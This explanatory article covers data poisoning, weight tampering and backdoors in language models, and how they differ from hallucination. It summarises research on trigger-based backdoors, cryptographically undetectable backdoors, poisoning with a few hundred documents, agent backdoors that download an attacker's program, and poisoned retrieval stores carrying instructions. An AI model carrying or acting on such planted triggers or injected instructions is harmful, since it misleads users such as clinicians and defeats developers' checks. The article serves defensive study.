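# Securing AI systems against data poisoning and tampering, and telling corruption apart from hallucination

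## Where an AI system can be corrupted, and what a hallucination is

Data poisoning and model tampering change an artificial intelligence (AI) system so that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Data poisoning means planting false or manipulative examples in the system's training data. Model tampering means deliberately altering the numbers that training produced or the program code that runs them. A faulty software update or a damaged file can also change a system's behavior by accident. Corruption covers both deliberate and accidental changes, while tampering refers only to deliberate ones.

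Most current research concerns language models, programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece. The best-known mistake these models make without any interference is the hallucination, a fluent false statement that can look identical to one caused by corruption.

Suppose a hospital gives its staff an assistant that runs on a language model. A nurse asks for the dose of a drug, and the assistant answers 50 milligrams in a confident, well-formed sentence. The correct dose is 5. The model may have guessed, the number may have come from an inaccurate web page, or someone may have planted it. To find out, the hospital has to know every point where the wrong number could have entered the system, and some of those points are several companies back in the supply chain.

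### From web pages to a running service

Few developers publish how they build a model from start to finish. The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, is an exception. It releases its Olmo 3 models with their data, code and saved copies from each stage, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process.

It starts with text the team collected from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. Automatic filters removed spam, fragments and non-English text, and a further step removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents. After adding academic papers, program code and some smaller sources, the team selected a final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from web pages. Nobody can read that much text, so programs do nearly all the checking.

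Write access is permission to change something, not just read it. Practically everyone has it for web text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can only add documents to the training text and knows nothing about the model's design. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace what they serve. The attacker can't control what happens to the planted text afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in the policy report *AI Integrity*, call the method "spray and pray" because the text may be filtered out. But filters can also help the attacker. The Olmo team scored web pages for quality and repeated the best-rated text up to seven times, so a planted page that scored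 well would have made up a larger share of the training text.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the training program shows the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the model's weights to make the right token slightly more likely. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable numbers that encode a model's core capabilities. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of them. Its pretraining took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors. That includes a shorter stage called midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens of selected material. Much of that material came from other models, including Google's Gemini, so the supply of training data also depended on other developers' systems.

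During training, the program regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at that point. The developer's engineers normally have write access to these files, and so does an intruder who steals an engineer's credentials. Each later stage of training starts from an earlier checkpoint and inherits whatever is in it. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate weights with its weights.

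A pretrained model continues text but is a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, the main part of what developers call post-training, makes it a better one. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 took about nine days and had three steps: training on model answers to imitate, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program rewards the good ones.

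Hu and colleagues describe fine-tuning data as usually private and safe, and Banerjee and Aarne agree that an attacker would mostly need inside access to tamper with it. But Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often gather this data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. Banerjee and Aarne observe that where a company learns from its users' ratings, a group of users can press "thumbs up" on bad answers. They also suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text because it seems to come from inside. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds that attackers can also target the reward model, a second model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Poisoned examples can teach it to give high scores to the wrong thing, and the main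 model then learns from those scores.

Our hospital would probably do none of this itself. It would take a finished model, perhaps one that another firm had already fine-tuned on medical text. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) describes this as ordinary practice among clinical researchers, who share trained weights because pretraining is so expensive. Every organisation in that chain was able to change the model at some point, and the hospital may not know who they all are. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), by Microsoft's security researchers, treats both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways for an attacker to run code on someone else's computer.

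Finally, there is the running service. Serving code loads the weights onto a computer, passes questions to the model and returns its answers. The hospital, or its supplier, writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before every user's question. Many services also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a document store for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) recommends this method for hospitals because it bases answers on sources the hospital has approved, without changing the weights.

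That convenience also makes tampering easier. A pharmacist who can edit the hospital's drug list, or anyone with that pharmacist's password, can change the assistant's answer from 5 to 50 without touching the model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports research in which a very small number of planted entries in a document store produced the attacker's chosen behaviour at a high rate, without any training. According to NIST, an underlying weakness is that a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so a retrieved document can also carry an instruction.

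### Readable code, unreadable weights

In a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors, Microsoft divides a language model into the weights ("large tables of numbers") and the code that turns those numbers into answers. An attacker can tamper with either, but the traces are quite different.

Suppose the hospital used a conventional dose calculator, in which one line of code multiplies the patient's body weight by 0.1, and someone changed 0.1 to 1. A reviewer comparing the old and new files would see a single altered line and understand at once what it does. If one weight in the language model moved from 0.0132 to 0.0141, a comparison would also reveal the change, but the number would have no readable meaning. No single weight holds the dose of a drug, because the information is spread over a great many weights, each of which also plays a part in countless other answers. Ordinary fine-tuning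 changes huge numbers of weights at once, so a long list of differences is normal and gives a reviewer almost no evidence of why the changes were made.

Banerjee and Aarne make the same contrast from the defender's side. They point out that security tools can flag modified code, while a poisoned example becomes part of what the model has learned. Code can still be dangerous, and Microsoft notes that an attacker can hide a malicious program inside a model file so that loading the file is enough to run it. Scanners exist for this familiar type of malware, but they have no malware to find in a file whose numbers simply differ from the intended ones.

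### Poisoning, backdoors and the attacker's aim

Terminology in this field is inconsistent. NIST uses "data poisoning" when the adversary controls part of the training data and "model poisoning" when the adversary controls the model's parameters. Microsoft uses "model poisoning" for any hidden behaviour that enters the weights during training, which includes much of what NIST calls data poisoning. The simplest approach is to sort attacks by where they enter. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the data the model learns from, and the developer's own training carries the effect into the weights. Weight tampering means changing the weights directly, by editing them, training a copy further, or replacing the file.

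Either route can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen word, phrase or situation, called the trigger. A backdoored hospital assistant might normally give correct doses but give ten times the correct amount whenever a question mentions one particular ward. Triggers can look strange or ordinary. Hu and colleagues tested a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the model will read it, and file paths containing a company's name, which already occur on that company's machines.

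Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. If 90 of 100 questions containing the trigger produce the tenfold dose, the rate is 90%. Rates from different experiments are comparable only if the researchers counted successes in the same way. For their headline results, Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the behaviour appeared at least once. This can raise the rate considerably, because a behaviour that appears in 5% of independent tries has a probability of 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%, of appearing at least once in 32 tries.

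A successful backdoor also leaves the model's other behavior unchanged. In the same experiments, the poisoned versions of the largest model averaged 58.5% on a set of standard ability tests, and the clean version averaged 58.3%. A hospital that compared them on these tests before buying would have had no reason to choose the clean version.

Banerjee and Aarne separate attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. Making an assistant unreliable about medicines in general would be sabotage, while making it quietly steer doctors towards a certain manufacturer's products would be subversion. They count a steady political slant, backdoors and what they call secret loyalties as subversion. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue an outsider's interests on its own initiative, without any trigger. They judged that current models were not yet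 capable of this.

They also consider sabotage fairly easy to detect, since performance tests would show the decline. That seems right for broad damage, but it is much less convincing in our nurse's case, where one wrong dose among thousands of correct ones would hardly move an average score.

Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when a thief copies the hospital's model or its patients' questions, and availability fails when the assistant goes offline. Integrity is freedom from unauthorised change, and it fails when the assistant still runs and leaks nothing but has been altered to answer 50. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had too little attention compared with the other two. Outages cost a company money straight away, and RAND has published a framework for preventing the theft of weights, but they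 knew of no equivalent for corruption. Defences against theft and corruption overlap, since stealing weights and tampering with them both require access to the files. Poisoned web text is an exception, because its author never has to enter the developer's systems.

### Hallucination and confabulation

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Such errors can occur without an attacker. Kalai and colleagues trace them to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. They also show that a model trained on error-free text would still make some errors, which a developer could avoid only by accepting some other drawback. For example, a model that always replies "I don't know"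 never states a falsehood but also never answers a question.

The birthday answers are also an example of confabulation, a hallucination whose content is arbitrary and changes when someone asks again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes another, KRAS G12D. The instructions were identical, and only the random seed differed, which is the starting number for the program's random choices among likely next words. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such answers to missing knowledge, which leaves the model without a stable basis for its answer.

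Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from other falsehoods that look like it, such as an error that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a common misconception. They think it unhelpful to call all of these "hallucination". The distinction matters to anyone who suspects tampering, because a false dose that a model has learned thoroughly from poisoned pages should behave much like an ordinary misconception, and little like the three birthdays.

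According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), hallucinations can originate in pretraining, in post-training or while the model is answering. Corruption can enter at all of those stages too, so knowing the stage at which an error arose would not be enough to tell whether it was a hallucination or the result of corruption.

### Six ways to arrive at 50 milligrams

For the nurse's wrong answer, the candidates are these:

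| Cause | How the assistant comes to answer "50" | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The training text rarely mentioned the drug, and the model guesses a plausible number | Hallucination, typically a confabulation |
| Innocently wrong sources | Several websites copied a misprint, "50" for "5.0", and the model learned it | Hallucination, but a consistent one |
| Poisoned sources | Somebody published the wrong dose so that developers would collect it | Tampering |
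| Altered weights | Somebody trained the wrong dose into a checkpoint or swapped the file; more rarely, a storage error damaged it | Corruption, usually tampering |
| Altered prompt or document store | Somebody edited an instruction or the drug list, on purpose or by a slip of the keyboard | Corruption, deliberate or accidental |
| Serving fault | A bug in the software drops the decimal point from "5.0", or fetches the entry for a different drug | Accidental corruption |

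The causes can combine. If the document store fails to respond one night, the assistant may fall back on what its weights contain, and a gap in its knowledge that had been harmless for months then affects a patient. A suspicious pattern does not prove intent, either. Microsoft warns that "benign failures" can also produce behaviour that resembles a backdoor, normal in most cases and different under specific conditions. If an assistant gets the dose wrong only when the question comes from one ward, it may have a planted trigger, or that ward's computers may still be running last month's software.

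## What theory says about detecting tampering

The hospital can only discover that one ward receives wrong doses if it tests the assistant with questions from that ward. Suppose it has no such suspicion and draws its test questions at random from the questions staff normally ask. If the trigger occurs in one prompt per million, a single random test misses it with probability 0.999999. The probability that 100,000 independent tests all miss it is

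0.999999^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a hospital that ran 100,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the planted behaviour. It would need roughly 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A large service that handles ten million prompts a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day.

This calculation understates the chance of missing the backdoor, because it assumes that the backdoor works every time and that somebody recognises the answer as wrong. If the trigger works in only 5% of cases, the probability of missing it rises to 99.5%. An attacker can also choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident, so random tests will almost never contain it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, make the same point about a bank that buys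 a loan-approval model. Random spot-checks measure the model's accuracy well but miss wrong decisions on rare applications.

An examiner who can read the training data or the weights has more evidence than one who sees only the model's answers. How much that evidence helps depends on what the examiner can assume about the data and the attacker.

### Searching the training data

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that searching for outliers, a common way to look for poisoned examples, can't work in general, because a trigger is just another feature of the data, like fur or grass in a photograph.

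They demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures and kept the label "cat", so every altered example was still correctly labelled. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a picture of something else contained a hat. In another demonstration, they left the training data untouched and showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". This fits most definitions of a backdoor, even though nobody had planted it.

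The same set of pictures could come from an attacker who added hats or from photographers who like cats in hats. A program given only the pictures must return the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Statisticians can pick out planted values when they know what the rest should look like, such as a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and web text is hardly easier to describe. In the hospital's case, a cancer ward may really use ten times the usual dose of some drug. Accurate training notes linking the ward to high doses would then look just like notes an attacker had planted.

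This part of the paper offers an argument with demonstrations but no formal impossibility proof. I have few objections to the logic.

 

Its practical consequence is that every detector depends on an assumption, which an attacker can try to violate. Khaddaj and colleagues found one behind each defence they reviewed:

- Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal representations. Attackers who know this can train for overlap.
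- Others assume a small or simple trigger, which a hat is not.
- Others assume that poisoned examples make the model worse on clean ones, but correctly labelled poison need not do so.
- Defences that guarantee protection against a limited number of poisoned examples assume that common features are enough for good accuracy. Real models also need rare ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more example. For instance, one more photograph of a rare dog breed helps the model a lot with that breed, but one more photograph containing grass changes almost nothing. They assume that the trigger is stronger, by some margin, than every other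 feature found in the same number of examples.

Their justification comes from how the attack works. The trigger does nothing without poisoned examples and works with all of them, so at some point in between, adding one more must have a large effect. If a natural feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's trigger first.

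To turn this into a detector, they train many models on random parts of the data and estimate how much including each example changes the output on every other example. Poisoned examples reinforce one another, so the detector looks for the group whose members do this most. They prove that this group is exactly the poisoned set if the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough. An exact search for the group is too slow in practice, so they use an approximate one, which worked well on small image models.

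The assumption failed in one of their eight set-ups, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem, but the researchers could diagnose it because they knew which images they had poisoned, which a real defender would not know. The computation required is another obstacle. Each set-up required training 100,000 models. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took 47 days, so repeating that 100,000 times on half the data would occupy the same computers for more than 6,000 years.

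### When the supplier plants the backdoor

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse the case where a company trains a model for a customer, which gives it almost complete control over the finished model, far more than someone who poisons web pages has. In their example, a bank's supplier delivers an accurate loan model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change to the application, and could sell this service to applicants.

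Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The supplier trains a model honestly, then adds a check that treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the altered model gives the output specified in the signed message. Otherwise, it gives the original model's output.

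The two models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An examiner who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature, which is computationally infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography. The construction also benefits the attacker because a rival who sees many doctored applications still can't produce a new one.

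A backdoor is called "undetectable" if no efficient program, given either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one, can tell which it has noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows at most as a polynomial in n, a number that sets the level of security. For the backdoor to be undetectable, every such program's advantage over guessing must shrink faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. In the "black-box" case, the program has only query access, meaning it can submit inputs and read outputs. In the "white-box" case, it also has the complete model, including every weight.

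The signature construction gives the guarantee against someone who can only query the model, but not against someone who reads the weights. It works for any classifier whose inputs are long enough to hold a signature. A neural network can carry out the signature check itself, without separate code, but the check is not disguised, so a careful reader of the weights might find it. That reader still could not produce an input that activates it.

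For the white-box case, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to much simpler networks. One has a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed during training. Each unit multiplies the input by its random weights and takes the cosine of the result. The attacker draws those weights from a distribution that looks random but has a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's decision. Telling these weights from untampered ones would amount to solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that Goldwasser and colleagues assume are infeasible even for quantum computers. They give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

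In these cases the supplier can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. A customer who demanded proof that the training was done correctly would also have to check where those numbers came from.

The white-box proofs do not cover modern language models, which have many layers and whose training changes weights throughout. The 2022 paper left open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers could survive such training. The query-access result applies to a language model restricted to answering yes or no, because such a model is a classifier. In principle, a supplier could therefore give it a backdoor that no feasible number of queries would reveal. Neither result shows that poisoned web pages can create an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would usually leave detectable traces.

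Further training by the customer may not help either. Any network can provably be rewritten so that ordinary gradient-based training leaves it unchanged. The rewritten version takes a majority vote among three copies of the network. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, which the other two outvote, so training finds no change that would improve the result. Anyone who inspected the network's structure would presumably notice the three copies.

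### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its defense to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. For example, a program might add numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for 50 + 7 directly, a user picks a random number, say 23, and asks for 50 + 23 and 7 − 23, which gives 73 and 84. The user then asks for 73 + 84 and gets 57. Each of the three answers is wrong about 15% of the time, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. If somebody had planted a false answer to 50 + 7, the user would almost never ask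 for that sum.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to models that predict numbers or categories. For a quantity that follows a straight-line rule, they query the model at two random points that lie on a line with the input of interest, extrapolate from the two answers to that input, and take the median over many repetitions. This needs no new training data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables. However, errors can grow in proportion to the number of variables, and an attacker can still influence the answer within that margin. They also have methods for polynomial rules and for a family that includes shallow decision trees.

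Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the cleaned-up predictions will be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, if two conditions hold. The model must be accurate on average, which a customer can check with a modest random sample. The true relationship must also have one of the simple forms, which the customer generally has to assume. They describe the results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real systems.

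If a model had learned to multiply body weight by 0.1, the hospital could use this approach by querying other body weights and working out the answer for the patient in question. But it can't work out the standard dose of one drug from the doses of unrelated drugs. Isolated facts like this can't be derived from other answers, and language models also make many of their ordinary mistakes on them.

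### The floor under ordinary errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) examines how often a pretrained model will make false claims about arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, even if everything in its training data is true. No rule predicts these facts, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen.

The derivation starts by estimating how often the next document would contain a fact missing from the training set. A method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates this as the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. This works because any training document could have arrived last, and its fact would then have been new only if no other document contained it. If 20% of the training documents contain such one-off facts, about 20% of future documents should contain facts missing from the training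 set.

The next step needs calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. A model that only repeated its training facts would give them all of its probability, although they make up just 80% of new text, so it would be miscalibrated. A calibrated model has to leave about 20% for unseen statements. It can't tell which of those are true, and plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber unseen truths, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods. Hence

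hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Their version for arbitrary facts, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If a model trains on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, then s is 0.20 and m is 364, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The corrections are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. The 2023 formula gives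 no useful lower bound in this example, because one of its corrections is 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, or 300/364, which is larger than s.

The 2025 proof relates a model's errors in generating statements to its errors in classifying them as valid or invalid. In the classification test, half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The test picks any particular error with probability 1/(2E), so an error that the model wrongly accepts is one it generates at least twice as often as the test picks it. The proof uses calibration to account for the valid statements that the model wrongly rejects. The rate at which the model generates errors is therefore at least about twice its error rate on the test, less small corrections. Because a model can't classify birthdays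 it has never seen well, it can't generate them reliably.

Even so, a finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though it would predict ordinary text poorly. Developers can train a model to abstain after pretraining, but most tests give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

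Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stating the penalty for errors in the question. Four leading models of 2025 abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine times the reward for a right one, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

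The theory also has limits that matter for the hospital. It gives no reason to expect errors about arithmetic and other matters that follow rules, or about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as a common drug's dose, which appears on thousands of pages. Kalai and Vempala also assume that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. According to *Innovation* (2026), if part of this assumption is dropped, a correction term grows with the size of the training set until the bound no longer implies any minimum hallucination rate. The paper also distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from the stronger claim that its hallucination rate is close to the share of missing facts.

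Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested experimentally how one-off facts and miscalibration affect hallucination. The size of the effects varied considerably between models and datasets, so they relied only on the general pattern. They also note that miscalibration depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown outside the laboratory. The bound applies most directly to models fresh from pretraining, since later training often makes them less calibrated. For an assistant in use, the bound is better at explaining why errors persist than at predicting how many there will be.

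### How ordinary errors hide planted ones

If an assistant never made ordinary mistakes, a single wrong dose would be enough to start an investigation. But suppose it gets 5% of questions about rare drugs wrong, and an attacker has planted false answers to another 5 questions in every 10,000. A test with 10,000 questions would produce about 505 errors instead of 500. Chance typically moves that total by about 22 in either direction, so the extra five would go unnoticed. The hospital would need about 760,000 questions for the planted errors to shift the total by twice its usual random variation, and it would have to know the ordinary error rate almost exactly. Investigating the wrong answers one at a time would not be much easier, because 99 out of 100 would be ordinary mistakes.

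Rare triggers make this worse. In the earlier example, 100,000 random tests had about a 10% chance of including the trigger. Even if they did include it, an ordinary error rate of 5% would leave the planted answer among about 5,000 other wrong answers.

However, hallucination explains some errors better than others. The theory would predict a wrong dose for an obscure drug, but a wrong dose for a common one is more suspicious. Even that doesn't prove tampering, since a model may also get well-documented facts wrong because its capacity is limited, as Kalai and Vempala note.

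Teaching a model to abstain also removes some of the errors that can hide a planted falsehood. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so the error rates above correspond to about 3,240 wrong answers from o4-mini and 1,120 from GPT-5-thinking-mini. If a model learned the falsehood thoroughly, it would probably state it confidently where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

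## Experiments that poison training data

Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack by the share of the training data the attacker controlled. On that view, larger models should be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker has to plant more poisoned documents. For Olmo 3, which was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be about 3.5 million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

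Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all models of the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each set and trained every combination three times.

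The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger, which is harmless and easy to measure. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. To test a model, the team gave it 300 openings of documents it had not seen, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 20, guessing the next token is about as hard as picking one of 20 equally likely options. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then visibly degraded. The runs without the trigger were the control, and they showed that the model could still write normally, so the gibberish came from the trigger and not from general damage.

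The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text.

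They repeated the test with a different behaviour, making the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its training from a checkpoint halfway through. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered, and their share (anywhere from 0.1% to 5%) hardly did. They also added a second control, a phrase that resembled the trigger. Straight after poisoning, some models switched language on this phrase too, which might have revealed the backdoor. Further training on clean text soon corrected this, but the response to the real trigger faded only slowly.

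Fine-tuning gave much the same result. The team used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. In all three cases, somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to produce German more than 80% of the time. They also planted a backdoor in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that switched off its refusals, and fitted a formula to those results:

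attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and b the number of poisoned examples in it. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit the same range of data, so this one can't be relied on for much larger sets. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when they lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights.

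### Reading a sample of the data

Suppose a developer has 100 million training documents, 250 of them poisoned, and pays people to read 100,000 chosen at random. The expected number of poisoned documents in the sample is 0.25, and the probability of drawing at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22.

At one document a minute, one person would need more than 200 eight-hour days to read the sample, and would have a 78% chance of finding no poisoned documents. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 1.2 million documents, which would take about ten working years. Real collections are often larger. The Olmo team, for example, had 9.7 billion documents left after removing duplicates. If 250 of those were poisoned, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including at least one.

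The reader also has to recognise a poisoned document. Random tokens stand out, but a tidy web page that gives 50 milligrams for the nurse's drug looks wrong only to someone who knows the dose. Software can scan every document, but if it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, the developer has to sort through 100,000 false alarms to find at most 250 poisoned documents.

### Ordinary tests and later training

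Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model and the original on eight standard ability tests, which don't contain the trigger. The largest difference between the two models' scores on any test was one percentage point.

In Souly and colleagues' Llama experiments, the original model got 95% right on a set of easy school science questions. A version fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples got 50%, and a version with 100 poisoned examples among its 1,000 got 75%. A customer choosing between the two fine-tuned versions on this test would have picked the one with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned version's training data was more varied, and that some of the lost marks came from answers in the wrong format. The results show that fine-tuning on clean data alone can cut a score by 45 points, so a drop after fine-tuning is not a sign of poison. They are not evidence that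 poison improves models, because they cover only one poisoned model and 100 questions.

More training may remove the effect of the poison. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with enough clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. They also tried a small stand-in for alignment training, the part of post-training meant to prevent unwanted behaviour, using German questions with English answers. Training on 50 to 100 of these greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and a similar exercise nearly eliminated it in Pythia.

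That is encouraging, but the examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know about a planted language switch has no particular reason to include German questions. Souly and colleagues also state that they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, and that more complicated behaviours might need more poison. Earlier research on whether backdoors survive had produced conflicting results.

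Hu and colleagues tested both a year later. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave each a full course of clean post-training to turn it into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, in this case by typing commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. Ability scores were almost identical with and without poison.

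When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the finished agent with 4 billion weights produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the agent with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. The trigger made of rare punctuation worked much less often, at 10.5% for the largest model. Clean models never produced the command.

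The attack seldom worked straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The first step of fine-tuning taught it that format, and the success rate for the file-path trigger in the largest model rose to 92%. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have declared it clean. Searching the post-training data would not have revealed the cause, because that data contained no poison.

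Neither result shows that 250 documents would be enough for every attack. That figure was measured before post-training, for models taught to produce gibberish after a trigger, which is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant. The 0.1% share amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500, using the rare punctuation, the largest model still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, but they trained only one model at that level.

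### False medical facts

A believable wrong answer is more dangerous to the hospital than gibberish, which staff would report within minutes. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested an attack that used no trigger. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with machine-written articles containing false medical claims, and trained models on the result.

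In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took about 2,000 articles, and the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. Reviewers judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The corrupted models scored as well as the clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

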